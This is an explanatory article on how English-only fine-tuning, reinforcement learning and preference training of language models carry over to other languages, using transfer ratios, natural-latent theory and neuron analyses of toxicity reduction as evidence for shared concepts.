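# Cross-lingual transfer of fine-tuning and safety training as evidence of shared concepts in language models

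## What is cross-lingual transfer, and why might it show that languages share a concept?

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when training a language model in one language changes how it behaves in another. Developers depend on it because most research on turning a raw model into an assistant uses English examples, but people talk to the assistant in dozens of other languages. Transfer is also possible evidence about a model's internal workings. If a model applies in Korean what it learned in English, it may use one concept for both languages rather than a separate one for each.

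In *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) took mT5, a public model whose original training text covered 101 languages, and trained it further on around 180,000 English examples, each a written instruction with the right answer. They then tested it in Korean on seven kinds of task that they had left out of the training examples, including summarising a text and judging whether a review is favourable. The average score rose from 29.9 to 46.2, although the extra training had included no Korean. A second copy of mT5, trained on Korean examples instead, reached 51.3.

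The same thing happens in newer models and with a different kind of training. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models on automatically checkable puzzles (arithmetic, logic, graphs, geometry). After training on English puzzles alone, the models' Korean scores rose by an average of 23.5 percentage points on the kinds of puzzle in the training set and by 9.7 points on other kinds. However, the models earned a small bonus for reasoning in English, and those trained with this bonus in a single language still reasoned in English about 90% of the time when a question came in a language outside their training. Some of the Korean gain may therefore come from better English reasoning about questions the models could already read.

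The source language is the language of the training examples, and the target language is the language of the test. Transfer is zero-shot when the fine-tuning examples include nothing in the target language. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024) uses the term this way for a model tuned only on English instructions and then prompted in other languages. Researchers in this field also call a test zero-shot when the *task* was missing from training. The Korean test of mT5 was zero-shot in both senses.

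### What training changes inside a model

A language model computes its output from input text using a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, which are set during pretraining. At each point in an enormous quantity of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. mT5 was pretrained on a variant of this task, filling in stretches of text that had been removed. Neither task requires anyone to label the languages or supply a dictionary.

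A multilingual model is pretrained on text in several languages, in amounts that vary widely. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes BLOOM, an older open model, as having 350 billion tokens in 46 languages, about 70% of them not English. Many later models use a much larger share of English text. According to *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, other languages made up 8% of the 9 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3.2 and 12% of the 11 trillion used for SmolLM3. Llama 3.2's 8% still comes to roughly 100 billion tokens for each of its seven supported non-English languages, far more than BLOOM's average per language. So a mostly English model may have been trained on more Spanish text than one advertised as multilingual. The languages with little training text are the ones outside the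 supported list.

Fine-tuning continues training the same network on far fewer, more carefully chosen texts. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with an answer to imitate, and training makes that answer more probable, token by token. Instruction tuning, which mT5 underwent, is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions.

Preference training works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a non-toxic one, and trained several models to favour the second. Their method was direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, DPO pushes up the quantity

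log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives to it. The frozen copy is there so that the model gets credit for changing its relative preference, and not for having liked the better answer all along. Fine-tuning of either kind need not touch every weight. For their larger models Li and colleagues trained only small added matrices, called adapters, which came to less than 2% of the trainable parameters.

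Supervised examples and preference pairs often come out of the same work. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on a Korean and English model from the company Naver, describes annotators who tried to provoke several versions of the model into harmful answers and gave each answer an overall score. The scores were used to make ranked pairs for preference training. When no answer received full marks, the annotator wrote a safe and helpful one for the supervised set. The two kinds of example may train the model to do different things with language. If every supervised answer is in English, the model also learns to imitate writing in English. In an English preference pair, both answers are in English, so language can't distinguish the better answer from the worse one. This is a reason, at least in principle, to expect cleaner transfer from preference training.

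Dobler and colleagues used another method, reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, an automatic checker grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

All of this concerns weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next once training is over. Activations are different: the model computes them afresh for each text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces them to lay readers as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. More exactly, the model works through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token position. Write h(ℓ, t) for the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to them:

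h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + u(ℓ, t)

Part of the update u comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and part comes from an MLP, which works on one position at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that the first layer's vector encodes little more than which token is at that position, while the model can read its next token directly from the last layer's vector. The vectors in between appear to be sums of simpler vectors that stand for particular things, such as a part of speech or the Golden Gate Bridge.

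A Korean sentence and its English translation share almost no tokens. If the model has a single variable for what both sentences mean, it has to compute that variable in the layers between input and output.

### Measuring how much carries over

A raw gain in the target language is hard to judge without knowing how much gain was available. The transfer ratio compares it with the gain from training in the target language itself:

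transfer ratio = (S − B) / (T − B)

B is the target-language score before fine-tuning, S the score after source-language training, and T the score after target-language training. For mT5 in Korean, (S − B) / (T − B) is (46.2 − 29.9) / (51.3 − 29.9), or about 0.76, so English training raised the Korean score about three quarters as much as Korean training did.

Subtracting B is important because much of a high S/T can reflect pretraining. The HyperCLOVA X report defines a similar score for English-to-Korean tuning but divides S by T directly. On the mT5 figures, that gives 0.90 instead of 0.76, but the untuned model would already get 0.58 by the same method.

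To see how the ratio behaves, suppose a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests using only English examples, then measures its refusal rates in three other languages. For comparison, the developer also trains a separate copy of the model in each of those languages.

| Target language | Refusal before | After English training | After training in that language | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
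| Korean | 20% | 65% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Swahili | 20% | 32% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Danish | 90% | 93% | 94% | 0.75 |

Korean and Danish have the same ratio, but the Danish one is nearly uninformative because the model already refused nine in ten requests, which left little room for any training to show an effect. With 200 test requests, two more refusals after English training would raise the Danish rate from 93% to 94% and the ratio from 0.75 to 1.00, while two fewer would lower the ratio to 0.50. A change of two refusals would move the Korean ratio by less than 0.02. When the starting rate is close to the ceiling, the three rates are much more informative than the ratio.

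The ratio also varies widely around its average. Among the seven Korean task types for mT5, it was 0.97 for multiple-choice questions about a document and 0.89 for summarising, but 0.44 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another and 0.24 for sentiment. For sentence completion it was slightly above 1, because the English-trained copy scored 0.2 points higher than the Korean-trained one. The ratio also depends on direction. It was about 0.46 from Korean to English, compared with 0.76 from English to Korean.

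Han and colleagues warn that their English and Korean training sets cover different mixtures of tasks, so some of the apparent gap between languages may come from the difference in tasks. On the sentiment task, when the researchers put the same Korean reviews inside English instructions laid out like the ones in training, the English-trained copy's score rose from 49.2 to 72.4, close to the Korean-trained copy's 74.1. Apparently it could judge Korean reviews quite well but had trouble with the Korean instructions or their unfamiliar layout. A low ratio alone therefore doesn't show that the model failed on the concept the task is supposed to test.

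The puzzle study gives a better-matched comparison because its tasks are the same in every language. On the kinds of puzzle used in training, English training raised French scores by 21.8 points and French training raised them by 25.6, a ratio of 0.85. English training raised Swahili scores by 17.3 points and Swahili training raised them by 32.2, a ratio of 0.54. The Swahili ratio is lower both because English training helped less and because Swahili training helped more. Korean has no ratio because none of the models were trained on Korean.

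Whether transfer looks successful also depends on who marks the answers. The HyperCLOVA X report found that LLaMA 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, replied in English around 98% of the time to a set of Korean questions, and that the AI judge tended to score the replies regardless of the mismatch. Someone who asked a question in Korean might not count an English reply as successful transfer.

### From a changed answer to a shared concept

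The basic inference goes like this:

1. Between the first test and the second, only English examples changed the weights.
2. The model's behaviour in Korean changed.
3. So some of the weights that the English examples changed are also in use when the model answers in Korean.
4. Perhaps those weights carry a concept common to the two languages.

The premises are matters of record, provided that no stray Korean got into the training set. The conclusion about weights is close to arithmetic. Let L_en be the model's error on the English examples and L_ko its error on the Korean test. In the simplest form of training, one small step changes the weights by −η∇L_en, where ∇L_en lists how strongly the English error responds to each weight and η is the size of the step. The Korean error then changes by approximately

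−η (∇L_en · ∇L_ko)

A weight contributes to this sum only if changing it affects both errors. Some training procedures also shrink all weights slightly regardless of the examples, but this effect is minor. The Korean error falls when the weight changes that help in English also help, on balance, in Korean.

The last step, from shared weights to shared concepts, is contested, because the formula has no term for concepts. Weights that both languages use could instead carry a habit of answer format, or a way of turning Korean into English first. In the mT5 experiment, the largest Korean gain from English training was on multiple-choice questions about a document, where the untuned model scored 37.4 and the English-trained model scored 84.7. A gain that large may come mostly from learning how to handle a passage, a question and a list of options presented together. Both languages use that skill,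 but few people would call it a shared concept of anything in the passage.

Researchers do take this last step. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on two English-only datasets, one of programming problems (Magicoder) and one of general instructions (Dolly), using a compassion test with items in many languages. The model trained on programming problems scored 32.1 points higher on the English items and 25.6 points higher on the others. The paper argues that language-specific memorisation can't explain the difference in the other languages, because all the training data was in English. That seems right. The paper also takes the result as support for a much larger claim, that coding and moral reasoning occupy separate parts of the model's internal representations. But a difference in test scores, in any number of languages, doesn't show where in the network coding or moral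 reasoning is represented.

Correlated gains raise the same difficulty. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) reports that across many English-only fine-tuning runs, gains on an English multiple-choice exam correlated with gains on its Chinese and Japanese versions. This is good evidence that the effect is common, but the correlation could come just as easily from a better general technique for multiple-choice exams as from subject knowledge shared across languages.

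### What a common concept would be

It would help to have a definition of a common concept that doesn't depend on how neural networks happen to work. One candidate comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. A latent variable is something that nobody observes directly and that an observer posits to explain what they do observe. Take observations X₁, …, Xₙ. A latent variable Λ is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

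- Mediation: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ), for some functions f₁, …, fₙ

Mediation means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one observation from another, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that any single observation is enough to work out Λ. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Well-separated regions all have the same temperature, so you can find it by measuring any one of them, and once you know it, the detailed motions in one region don't help you predict those in another.

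Real cases meet the conditions only roughly, so the definition allows an error ε. For mediation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the true distribution P(X, Λ) and the product P(Λ) ∏ P(Xⱼ | Λ) must be at most ε. For redundancy, the entropy H(Λ | Xⱼ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xⱼ, must be at most ε for every j.

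Suppose the observations are one request written in several languages: X_en in English, X_ko in Korean, X_sw in Swahili. The obvious candidate for Λ is what the request asks for. It satisfies redundancy if a competent reader can work it out from any one version. It satisfies mediation if, once you know what the request asks for, the Korean wording doesn't help you guess the English wording. Neither condition holds perfectly. Korean verb endings mark how formally the speaker addresses the listener, and an English version often leaves this open, so the level of formality fails redundancy and is not part of Λ. Mediation may fail slightly if one version is a translation of another, because the two may share accidental features, such as an odd order of points, that go beyond what the request asks for.

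For safety training, this definition implies that harmfulness is a function of the natural latent over a set of translations, not the natural latent itself. Suppose there are four equally likely requests, two harmful and two harmless, each with one fixed wording per language. Which request it is is a natural latent over the English and Korean versions and holds 2 bits of information, while whether it is harmful holds 1 bit. Harmfulness satisfies redundancy, because either version is enough to determine it. It fails mediation, because among the two harmful requests the English version still determines which one the Korean version is, so the versions share another bit. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable satisfying mediation determines every variable satisfying redundancy, so the natural latent must determine whether the request is harmful.

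Harmfulness does become a natural latent over a different set of observations. Suppose a coin toss decides between harmful and harmless, and we then independently pick an English request and a Korean request of that kind. The two requests have only the result of the toss in common, and we can infer it from either one. Whether languages share a concept of harm therefore depends partly on the choice of observations, and unrelated requests isolate harm better than translations do.

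Natural latents don't always exist, and sometimes they exist only for larger chunks of data. One roll of a die reveals little about whether the die is biased, so the bias fails the redundancy condition over single rolls. It roughly satisfies the condition over two batches of 500 rolls. A short, ambiguous request, like a single roll, may reveal too little about a latent to satisfy the condition.

These conditions matter because of a theorem about two observers, Alice and Bob. Suppose they make the same predictions about two observations, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If both variables are natural, each determines the other. In this sense, different minds or models would find the same concept.

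The guarantee only weakly constrains the inside of any one model. Bob's variable can be anything that satisfies mediation, however much extra information it carries, and Alice's may be a very complicated function of it. A model that handled English and Korean requests with entirely separate weights could still contain the natural latent in this sense, but training it in English would not change how it handles Korean. Conversely, a model might compute some variable in the same way from both languages, and so show a lot of transfer, even though the variable is a quirk of its own training that no other observer would find useful.

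*Latent confusion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a related distinction between a latent variable, which is a hypothesis about the hidden causes of data, and a latent state, which is a representation inside a trained model that a researcher can edit. The essay's test for a latent state is whether the same edit has the same effect across paraphrases. This test extends naturally to translations. A *shared latent* is a variable that one model computes from text in several languages and uses in the same way for each. Unlike a natural latent, which is a property of the texts, a shared latent is a property of the model.

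Cross-lingual transfer can be evidence that languages share a latent variable within a single model. To argue that a concept is natural, one would want to find the same variable in models with different designs and training data, or to analyze the texts themselves. Dobler and colleagues found substantial transfer in each of their nine models, which came from three families, so the effect does recur. But their scores can't show whether the same variable produces it each time, and the models learned from much the same internet data, so their results aren't independent.

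## How much of ordinary instruction tuning carries over to other languages?

The first models to show cross-lingual transfer were encoders, which turn text into vectors but cannot generate text. Around 2019, when encoders were the usual multilingual models, researchers added a small classifier to turn the vectors into a label, fine-tuned the model on English examples of a task, and tested it in other languages. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) recounts this early work. Multilingual BERT, an encoder from Google, could learn a task in one language and perform it in another. Later experiments showed that sharing weights between languages mattered more for this than sharing vocabulary.

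BLOOMZ and mT0, released in 2022, are versions of BLOOM and mT5 that were instruction-tuned on a large mixture of tasks. Tuning on English examples alone again improved results in other languages, even some that the developers had not deliberately included in pretraining. But in most of the tests, the models only had to choose among fixed answers. People now expect an assistant to write a whole reply, which can go wrong in more ways. A reply to a Korean question can follow the instruction but be in English, or it can be fluent but factually wrong.

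### Grading the parts of a reply separately

Nadezhda Chirkova and Vassilina Nikoulina graded these qualities separately in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B, whose pretraining text was about 98% English, on 15,000 English instructions with answers, then gave it instructions in French, Portuguese and Russian. Fluent speakers graded the replies to 30 instructions per language from 0 to 2. Replies in the wrong language counted only toward the grade for choice of language. For comparison, the researchers trained one copy on 1,000 English examples and another on the full 15,000 along with their machine translations into the three test languages.

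| Grade (0 to 2) | English questions, 15,000 English examples | Other languages, 15,000 English examples | Other languages, 1,000 English examples | Other languages, 15,000 examples plus translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.27 | 1.96 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.25 | 1.82 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1.47 | 1.79 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
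| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

With enough English examples, the model nearly always replied in the user's language, fluently and coherently. Factual accuracy dropped much more. The model explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in the other languages, so it evidently had facts that it failed to use when the question wasn't in English. Training on translated instructions didn't help. The accuracy grade was lower, and although that grade came from a small sample of 30 questions per language, automatic grading of 113 questions per language also gave a lower score (1.49 against 1.61).

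The learning rate and the amount of data made a large difference. Transfer worked at a learning rate (the step size η in the formula for a training step) of 0.00001. At ten times that rate, the model began to mix languages and misspell words, and at a tenth of it, some replies became irrelevant. Adapters, however, needed the higher rate. The copy trained on 1,000 examples was nearly as good as the others in English but far worse in other languages, so testing only in English would have missed the problem. A 1,000-example sample of the larger dataset gave similar results, so the cause is the number of examples, not their content. Every copy trained for the same 1,000 steps, so the model saw each example in the small dataset many more times, which probably made it overfit to English.

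Instructions about format carried over unevenly. When asked for markdown formatting, the model complied in 92% of English cases and 100% of Russian ones. When asked to format the answer as a web page, it complied in 57% of English cases and 14% of Russian ones.

### Recognising the instruction

Han and colleagues also tested mT5 in the opposite direction, from Korean to English. They trained a copy of the model on KORANI, a collection of 51 Korean datasets they had assembled. Its average score on English tasks rose from 40.5 to 48.1, while a copy trained on English reached 56.9. The transfer ratio was therefore low, at 0.46, because the Korean-trained copy gained 7.6 points and the English-trained copy gained 16.4.

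Much of that shortfall came from the instructions. When Han and colleagues translated the English instructions into Korean but left the task texts in English, the Korean-trained copy scored 51.4. When they also matched the instructions to the style of the Korean training set, it scored 54.1. Measured against the same untuned score, the transfer ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.66 with translation alone and to 0.83 with both changes. In the other direction, the English-trained copy also did better with the familiar English instructions that had helped on the sentiment task. Its average over all seven Korean tasks rose to 51.8, just above the Korean-trained copy's 51.3. This kind of transfer is easier because only the task text is in the new language.

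One result comes closer to isolating a single skill, natural language inference, which is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. A copy trained on both the English and the Korean datasets, with all inference examples removed, scored 44.5 on Korean inference, not far above the 33 that guessing would give. Adding the English examples of the held-out tasks, including inference, raised this to 58.4. Attaching Korean instructions to some of the English data raised it to 76.7. None of the training sets contained Korean inference examples, so the model must have applied to Korean sentences a skill it was trained on in English.

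Training a model in the language it will be used in usually still works best. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares models trained in English, Spanish or Basque to grade other models' answers. Models trained in the language of the test did best, but models trained in a different language still did better than models without this training.

### Which language to answer in

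English examples fit both the rule "answer in English" and the rule "answer in the user's language". Which rule the model learns seems to depend on its pretraining and training settings.

Researchers have disagreed about how common wrong-language answers are. Chirkova and Nikoulina found them rare after choosing the learning rate carefully, and contrasted this with the conclusions of Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*. Shaham and colleagues took Google's PaLM 2, which was pretrained on text in hundreds of languages, and fine-tuned it on examples in one language at a time. They inspected the replies and found that the model consistently answered in the language of the question, whichever language it was tuned on.

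English instruction tuning carries over less well in models with less multilingual pretraining. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) trained several models on 10,000 English examples and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5, with an automatic 1 for any reply in the wrong language. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.05 in English, 3.38 in Spanish, 1.54 in Korean and 1.44 in Arabic. The 7B version of Aya 23, a family of multilingual models, averaged 3.44 in Korean and 3.31 in Arabic. Because of the automatic 1, a low average in Arabic could come from bad replies in Arabic or good replies in English. If Llama's replies in Arabic averaged 3, an overall score of 1.44 would mean that nearly four in five of its replies were in another language.

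Dobler and colleagues in effect tested the two rules on the language of reasoning instead of the language of the answer. They trained some models on puzzles in a single language, with a bonus for reasoning in the language of the question. When a question came in a new language, these models reasoned in their training language 51% of the time and in the language of the question 35% of the time. Models trained with the same bonus on 11 languages consistently reasoned in the language of the question, even when it was not one of the 11. When all the training questions are in one language, always using that language and matching the language of the question are the same behavior, and training in several languages removes this ambiguity.

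### Adding a few examples in other languages

Instruction tuning in one language partly carries over to others, and adding a handful of examples in other languages can improve the results substantially. Shaham and colleagues translated 4,640 English training examples into 11 other languages. They compared each model's replies with those of a copy trained entirely in the test language, so a score of 50% means the two are equally good. A model trained only on Hindi, the weakest source language, still scored over 30% in nine of the 11 other languages. They then replaced just 40 of the English examples with examples in the other 11 languages, fewer than four per language on average, and scores in those languages rose substantially. In a second experiment, the training mixture contained only five languages besides English, and scores also rose in six languages that it left out.

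The four examples must be making it easier for the model to use what it learned in pretraining, because they are too few to teach it Hebrew or much about the world. The model was also already replying in the right language without them. Another model assigned the scores, but its judgments agreed with people's 75% to 80% of the time in the four languages the researchers checked.

Shaham and colleagues tested seven Slavic languages and found no clear sign that transfer is stronger between more closely related languages. Slovak and Czech speakers can understand each other, yet training in Slovak helped Czech less than training in any of the other five languages did.

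How much the extra examples help depends on the model and the task. Shimabucoro and colleagues added examples in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. Aya 7B's average rating for following instructions rose from 3.64 to 3.88 with 400 examples per language, then levelled off. On mathematics, the same model needed roughly 13 times as many to reach its peak. Llama had more room to improve, and its Korean rating rose from 1.54 to 2.23 with 800 examples per language, none of them Korean. Aya 35B was already at 4.26 with English examples alone, and adding languages raised its average to 4.34 at best. In the smaller models, though, the gap between languages in the training mixture and those outside it stayed about the same.

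Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on newer models in *English is Not All You Need*. They did 220 training runs on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, using school mathematics and writing commands for software tools as the tasks. Adding one second language to English raised median accuracy in that language by 8.4 points on mathematics and 9.3 on commands. The gains were 1.6 and 3.4 points in languages outside the training mixture, and 3.4 and 0.9 points in English. Some of the English gain may come from extra training, because the bilingual training sets added a translation of every English example and so were twice as large.

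The same study compared a model trained on nine languages, but not the test language, with one trained on English and the test language. For Spanish and Japanese, the nine-language model always did at least as well. For languages the study classes as low-resource, such as Bengali and Swahili, it matched the two-language model in 62.5% of cases and never beat it. Variety in the training data can replace direct examples for languages the model already handles well, but can only partly replace them for the rest.

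### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which adds another choice of language. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, fine-tuned four models on 20,000 English examples of such reasoning. They then posed mathematics problems in nine other languages and had the models reason either in English or in the language of the question. One of the four, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved 94.6% of the problems in English. Its results in some of the other languages were:

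| Language of the question | Solved, reasoning in English | Solved, reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Chinese | 96.0% | 70.6% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |
| Average of all nine | 90.4% | 62.0% |

The model understood Telugu problems almost as well as English ones and had the skill to solve them, but it mostly failed when it had to write the solution in Telugu. Any overlap between the two languages here is in how the model understands the problem. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model pretrained on 29 languages instead of 119, saw its average score fall from 80.4% to 32.3% when it wrote solutions in the language of the question instead of English.

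Models tend to switch to English on their own. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai, 2025) found that two reasoning models often did so partway through, even when the prompt was entirely in another language.

Reinforcement learning seems to carry over to other languages better than supervised training. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025), supervised training on English mathematics often gave weak or negative transfer to some languages, while reinforcement learning more often gave gains. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also favours reinforcement learning, and reports that training on Chinese or German problems helps other languages more than training on English ones. Similarly, Dobler and colleagues found that training on Russian or Japanese added 26.3 points in Korean, compared with 23.5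 for training on English, possibly because their models mostly reasoned in English and only the foreign-language puzzles gave them practice in getting from foreign text to English reasoning.

Losses also carry over to other languages. After the puzzle training, three already instruction-tuned Qwen3 models got worse at hard mathematics, by an average of 12 to 16 points in the training language and 14 to 21 in other languages. Training on English puzzles mostly avoided these losses.

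Knowledge again transfers less well than reasoning. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Hu and colleagues found in 2024 that reasoning which needs no outside facts transfers almost completely between languages, while recalling facts does not. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that letting English-tuned models reason for longer improved their mathematics in other languages but could lower their scores on questions about everyday cultural knowledge. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a model trained on English examples of hate speech could detect some hate speech in other languages but did poorly on slurs. A model may have a general concept of contempt for a group, but it can't learn from English examples which Portuguese words express it.

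## Does preference training in English carry over, and by what mechanism?

Toxicity is a useful test case for shared concepts, because an insult in Korean and one in English can mean much the same thing with no words in common. Li and colleagues trained six models to prefer non-toxic English text and found that they became much less toxic in other languages too, although earlier work on refusing harmful requests had found little transfer. Their method, DPO, adjusts the model's weights to minimise

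L = −E log σ(βΔ)

Δ, the difference of log ratios given earlier, measures how much more strongly the model in training favours the better answer y⁺ to a prompt x over the worse answer y⁻ than its frozen copy does. E is the average over all pairs in the training set, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number the researchers choose.

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss on each pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising Δ, and the gradient from each pair shrinks as σ(βΔ) approaches 1. σ(βΔ) reaches 0.9 when Δ is about 22 if β = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used for their smaller models, but when Δ is only 4.4 if β = 0.5. A higher β therefore tends to keep the model closer to the original.

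### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li and colleagues trained the models on the 24,576 English pairs described earlier and tested them on about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Some prompts are professional translations from English, and others target toxicity specific to one culture. The models wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and an automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The main measure is the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic, defined as a score of 0.5 or more.

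| Model | Weights trained | Chance of a toxic continuation, before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Adapters | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapters | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | Adapters | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya-23 8B | Adapters | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

Toxicity fell proportionally less in the larger models, but this may be because they were trained with adapters. BLOOM 1.7B also stayed more toxic when the researchers trained it with adapters instead of adjusting all its weights. In percentage points, Llama 3's toxicity fell slightly more than mGPT's, from a much higher starting level.

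These figures are averages over 17 languages. English is probably one of them, because Li and colleagues chose languages that Perspective supports, and *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that it supports 17 in total. Including English makes little difference, though. Even if training had cut mGPT's English rate from 100% to zero, the average for the other 16 languages would still have fallen from 43.5% to 4.1%.

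The study trained no models in the target languages, so we can calculate only a lower bound on the transfer ratio. Training in those languages could have lowered mGPT's rate by at most 46.8 points, to zero. English training lowered it by 42.9 points, so the ratio is at least 0.92. The same calculation gives a ratio of at least 0.59 for Aya-23.

A fall in toxicity doesn't show what the models learned. The training prompts came from Wikipedia text, and in the paper's English and Spanish examples, the trained mGPT continues a hateful opening with something like a news report. Learning to write like a reporter would lower toxicity in every language without requiring a concept of toxicity. The continuations also became less natural. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts them, rose from 18.7 to 23.7 for mGPT. Some of this rise is hard to avoid, because about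 40% of the prompts already contain toxic words, which make a polite continuation unexpected. General knowledge seems to have survived, since BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three multiple-choice tests, each in four languages, changed by less than a point.

Supervised training may transfer less well on this task, but the evidence is thin. Beniwal and colleagues fine-tuned Aya Expanse 8B on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time. Training in German or Spanish lowered average toxicity across seven languages by 9 to 10 points from 23 out of 100, but training in English changed it by only about two points. Their training sets were tiny and had no toxic examples to contrast with the neutral ones, so the data, rather than the method, could explain why their result differs from Li and colleagues' result.

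### The neurons behind the change

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in mGPT's MLPs, also called feed-forward layers. Each MLP consists of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors. Its key vector k determines what the neuron responds to, and its value vector v is what the neuron contributes to the output. Given an input vector h, the MLP adds

Σⱼ g(kⱼ · h) vⱼ

where the sum runs over the neurons in that layer. The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into something close to zero. The number g(kⱼ · h) is the neuron's activation, and it is large when h points in a similar direction to the key vector.

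mGPT has 24 layers of 8,192 neurons, which makes 196,608 in total. The researchers narrowed these down to 36, using only English data:

1. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction in the last layer's vectors, to tell toxic comments from others. It was right 94% of the time, though always answering "not toxic" would have been right about 90% of the time.
2. They ranked all the value vectors by how closely they pointed in the probe's direction, and kept the top 100.
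3. Of those, they kept the 36 whose neurons were active on average while the model continued toxic prompts.

They then checked whether these neurons worked the same way in other languages. A neuron's value vector makes some tokens more likely, and several of the 36 value vectors promoted related words in many languages at once. One promoted words about propaganda and corruption in both English and Russian. Toxic prompts in many languages also activated the same neurons, so the key vectors were multilingual too. After English DPO, the average activation of the 36 neurons fell in every language.

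Directly lowering the activations of all 36 neurons, with no training, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising four of them made the model continue a harmless opening with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. This is good evidence for a shared latent, because the neurons were chosen with English data and editing them had similar effects in other languages.

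It is less clear that the shared latent is toxicity. The researchers could not assign a toxic theme to at least 11 of the 36 neurons, and some of those promote only word fragments. They labelled another neuron as sexual content, but it mostly promotes words for "woman" and "girl" in languages from Spanish to Greek. Turning that neuron down might make the model write less about women in general.

These neurons may also explain only part of DPO's effect. Li and colleagues lowered the activations by amounts they chose themselves, which may be larger than the changes DPO makes. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in English in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They trained four models with DPO on the same number of pairs, then set only the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after training. If DPO works by lowering those neurons' activations, this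 should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. Changing the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

Most of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. Neurons that push toward toxicity generally became a little less active, and neurons that push away from it became a little more active. When Yang and colleagues copied the changes in the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity (about half of all MLP neurons), Llama's toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 after DPO itself.

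This weakens the account based on a few neurons, but not necessarily the case for a shared concept. If thousands of neurons each push activations slightly along a toxicity direction, English training can still reduce toxicity in Korean, provided that direction also represents toxicity in Korean. Yang and colleagues tested only English prompts, so their experiment can't show whether it does.

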